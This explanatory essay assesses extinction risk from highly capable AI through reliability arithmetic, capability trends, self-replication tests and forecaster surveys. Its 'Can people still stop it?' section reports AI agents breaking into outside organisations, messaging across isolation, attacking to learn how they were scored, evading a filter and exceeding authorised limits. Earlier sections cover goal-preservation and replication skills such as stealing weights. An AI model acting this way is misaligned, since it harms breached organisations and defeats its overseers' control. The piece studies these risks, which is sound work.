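The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen where the parts of a system affect one another in ways nobody can fully foresee,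 and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anybody to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, in his view, because they make the system more complex.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations, such as air traffic control and US aircraft carriers, that had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. Their staff trained constantly, kept backups of important equipment, checked one another's work and were rewarded for reporting their own mistakes. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck could stop a landing. Commercial aviation as a whole has a similar record, with seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024.

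The evidence does not clearly favour either theory. The accident at Three Mile Island was more foreseeable than Perrow suggested. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a power station in Ohio, and the operators there had misread the situation in the same way. Nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island. A more reliable organisation would have passed the lesson on.

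The political scientist Scott Sagan (1993) tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more close calls than he had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear he had mistaken for an intruder climbing a fence, and set off the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm and sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them from taking off. Sagan thought the record fitted Perrow's theory better, although no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident.

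Reliable organisations have also learned a lot from disasters. Flying is safe today partly because investigators have studied thousands of crashes. An AI could learn from small environmental failures in the same way, but if it made the Earth unsurvivable, nobody would be left to benefit from what it learned.

### A century of small risks

Even very reliable limits can add up to a large risk. As an illustration, suppose that an AI has to keep 15 conditions within bounds, and that each has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying there in any given year. If the failures are independent and nobody can repair them, the chance that all 15 hold for a century is

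0.999^(15 × 100) = 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 22 per cent.

The chance that at least one limit fails is therefore about 78 per cent. This standard of reliability is reasonable. The world's nuclear power stations have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the cores of five large reactors have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is one for every 4,000 reactor-years. If the 15 limits were that reliable, the chance of at least one failure in a century would still be about 31 per cent.

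Repairing failures before they kill everybody greatly changes the result. The next table shows the effect of repairing some share of them, with reliability still at 99.9 per cent.

| Failures repaired in time | Chance of extinction in 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 14% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
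| 99.9% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 14% |

Cutting the share of failures that go unrepaired to a tenth of its previous level keeps the Earth safe for ten times as long. But a risk that recurs every year has to keep falling for safety to be permanent, so the AI would have to keep getting better at preventing or repairing failures.

The longer people can survive a failure, the more likely an AI is to repair it in time. Suppose repairs take five years on average and an unfinished repair is equally likely to be completed at any moment. If people can survive a failure for 20 years, only about 2 per cent of repairs (e^(−20/5)) come too late. If they can survive it for only one year, as might happen when harvests fail, about 82 per cent come too late. Food stores and shelters would therefore make the limits much safer.

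The calculation is too pessimistic if the limits tend to fail together. Fifteen limits that always failed together would have only about a 10 per cent chance of failing in a century. But repair would then probably be harder, because whatever broke them all, such as a change in the AI's goals, might also stop the AI from repairing them. People could not take over the repairs if the AI was prepotent.

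The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. According to Koçak and colleagues, he argues that guaranteed safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, even while modifying itself. This is a good objection to promises of guaranteed safety, but it is less convincing as a prediction of extinction, because a system with many faults can still be safe for a very long time if it finds and repairs them.

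An AI might even keep to its limits better than human institutions do. Governments change their policies every few years, whereas Omohundro expected advanced AI to protect its goals from alteration. That tendency would help preserve the Earth if people had given the AI the right goals, but it would also make any mistake in those goals very hard to correct.

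## How close is AI to such power, and how likely do forecasters think extinction is?

The human fragility argument is about what would happen if somebody deployed prepotent AI, so the total risk also depends on how likely deployment is. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody deploys prepotent AI this century, and a 50 per cent chance that it then makes the Earth unsurvivable. The risk is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. Someone who thinks deployment is certain, but sees only a 10 per cent chance that it would make the Earth unsurvivable, gets the same total. We therefore can't tell from someone's estimate of the total risk whether they accept Critch and Krueger's argument.

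In 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote that the AI systems then in use were too limited to threaten humanity. They thought AI might become prepotent by outdoing people at research and production, by copying itself very fast, or by persuading nations to give up control. AI has since improved in all these respects, though very unevenly.

### Research without people

METR tests AI models on software tasks that people have also done, and estimates each model's 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert takes to do tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every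 five months. Another 35 months at the same pace would bring the horizon to 2,160 hours, roughly one person's working year. An AI would need far more than that to outdo the whole world's scientists and industry, although many copies of a model can work at once.

The recent figures are also very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could show its limits. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

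METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially at some tasks but are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

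METR also compared how much people and AI agents must spend to make a small language model train faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of improvement, a figure METR considers very uncertain. With up to $10,000 per attempt, the two best of six AI models achieved improvements of 1 and 1.5 per cent. The project's maintainer thought many of the ideas were unoriginal.

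### What the developers report

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

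OpenAI warned that some of this increase may have occurred because researchers changed which tasks they gave to agents. The agents' abilities also vary widely. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. Work that looks complete can contain mistakes that people have to find and correct.

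People still supply most of the important ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

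Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Using data from Google and OpenAI, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. This is good evidence that well-defined tests are easier than ordinary work, but his estimates depend partly on which tasks researchers delegate to AI. He also adjusted the OpenAI figure because some of the tasks there were unclear or impossible.

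The evidence for rapid progress comes mainly from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered this figure very uncertain too. Employees guessed that AI made them 12 times as productive. METR gave these guesses little weight because they were made quickly and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

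Anthropic's threshold for this danger, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company did not believe it had reached that point. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in the speed of progress, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is just short of the threshold, and the gap is well within METR's margin of error.

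Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Other explanations for the speed-up are possible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it, whereas METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

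All of these figures concern software research. An AI that could do all of that research might still be unable to build a power station or a chip factory.

### Copying itself

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. Its *RepliBench* (2025) contains 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover obtaining money and computers, stealing the files that make up a model, starting a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent computers and steal weakly protected files, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

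An AI that succeeds in only 7 per cent of independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 52 per cent. To escape in practice, an AI would have to succeed at several of these steps in a row, and a failed attempt might alert somebody.

Success rates on the institute's replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent by the end of 2025. The institute still thought replication attempts were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

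Critch and Krueger meant a stronger ability to multiply and use up the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene. A model can copy its own files but not the chips it runs on. Until machines can make chips without people, the number of copies that can run at once depends on how many chips people have made and how well they guard them.

### Persuading people

AI is probably closest to human experts at persuasion, at least in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political questions with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

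In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and other colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Persuading a country to give up control of its resources is much harder than winning a donation. The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and nobody tried to persuade them of the opposite over the following months. A government would also have to overcome opposition from parties, courts and voters. Still, an AI could hold millions of conversations at once, and experiments with one conversation per person do not measure the combined effect.

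### Can people still stop it?

Even an AI with all of these abilities would not be prepotent if people could stop it. In 2026 several AI agents got into computer systems without permission. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scoring the agents.

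Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Some of the breaches dated back to April and had gone unnoticed for months. OpenAI took about a week to find that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face.

Once the companies knew, they could respond. OpenAI contained its agents and suspended some training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would pause nearly all work in which its most capable models used tools, after another agent had evaded a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

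These responses show that the systems were not prepotent. They ran on computers that people owned and could switch off, and a single company could stop them. But the incidents also give us less reason to assume that people would notice a dangerous system in time, and the pauses were voluntary. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

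The biggest limit on AI's power is that it still depends on people to help run mines, power stations and chip factories, which robots cannot run alone. People could therefore stop AI by refusing to work, unless they had come to rely on it too much to refuse.

### How soon might this change?

METR's report on Anthropic alarmed some well-known forecasters. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks AI systems that had gone through one could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months either a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Either event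 would leave most people alive, so he was not predicting extinction.

Mother Jones points out that these warnings come from a small community, and that most of its members still think the extreme dangers are a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that people will lose control of the future that year.

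A broader panel expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, surveyed AI experts and others in April and May 2026, before METR's report. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happens before 2100. Under the survey's demanding definition, the AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition did not require robots or the ability to resist shutdown, so prepotent AI could come later still.

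### Surveys about extinction

The next table gives median estimates from several surveys. The survey questions differ in important ways, particularly in whether they include disasters that people would survive.

| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Machine learning researchers | That AI better than people at every task would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 5% |
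| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | That AI causes extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Other researchers in the same survey | The same, but only because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | That AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | The same | 3% |

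In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, invited people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals to take a survey. About 15 per cent of them replied, or 2,778 people. People who worry about AI may have been more or less willing than others to reply, so the sample may not represent the field. The question about loss of control covers only some of the disasters in the broader question, so its answer should have been lower, but it was twice as high, probably because the wording made people think of a particular way things could go wrong.

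The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events over a few months or years) and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were alive. Participants debated in teams and earned money for persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts, but the two groups' forecasts ended almost as far apart as they had started.

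The institute later found that both groups had underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The experts did better on this question, but participants who made accurate short-term forecasts were not consistently more or less worried about extinction, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of that risk.

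In a second project, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. After weeks of discussion, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, at about 20 per cent. The other group put it at about 0.1 per cent. Yet both groups thought it around 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks by then. Dividing each estimate by 0.9 gives an implied chance of catastrophe, given such AI, of about 22 per cent for the worried group and 0.1 per cent for the other. The groups therefore disagreed almost entirely about how likely such AI would be to cause a catastrophe, although AI of that kind is not necessarily prepotent.

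The general public's estimates depend even more on how the question is asked. The institute asked college graduates in the United States about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 per cent when they answered as a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". People who have never thought about very small chances probably don't have a stable estimate.

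### The natural rate of extinction

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how likely it is that asteroids, volcanoes or other natural events will end the species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving that long is

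(1 − μ)^200,000.

If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000, people would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving until now, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that the rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance of survival would have been about 10 per cent, so they thought the rate was probably lower than that too. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7 and 0.11 per cent, both below Critch and Krueger's upper estimate of about 1 per cent. Using the roughly two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed lowers the second limit to about 0.01 per cent a century.

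The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent for AI, spread over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, is about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is more than four times the limit of 1 in 87,000 for natural extinction, and the AI experts' figure is about 34 times that limit. So even the less worried group in the tournament considers AI more dangerous than nature. However, the figures for AI are judgements about something that has never happened, whereas the natural rate is based on a long record of human survival.

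### Do the separate causes add up?

Participants in the tournament estimated the probability of extinction from several individual causes and from any cause. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38 per cent for AI, about 0.07 per cent for nuclear war, 0.01 per cent for engineered disease and 0.004 per cent for natural events other than disease. These add up to a little under 0.5 per cent, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1 per cent. Specialists in each danger gave 3 per cent for AI, 0.55 per cent for nuclear war and 1 per cent for engineered disease. These add up to about 4.6 per cent, but the median among all experts for extinction from any cause was 6 per cent.

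The separate estimates here add up to less than the total, whereas in the studies of how people judge causes of death they added up to more. One reason may be that the total includes causes that participants weren't asked about separately, such as an unknown technology. Medians also don't have to add up, even if each participant's own estimates do. If three people each give a different danger 3 per cent and the other two dangers zero, the median for each danger is zero, but the median total is 3 per cent.

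None of these surveys included a question about AI that kills people by changing the air, water, climate or food supply. A researcher who answered 5 per cent may have been thinking of engineered disease or war, or of no particular cause. The questions were also not conditional on prepotent AI existing, so the answers do not estimate the probability that Critch and Krueger call "likely". Greenblatt's 15 per cent for extinction through industrial expansion after an AI takeover is a closer match, but it is one person's guess.
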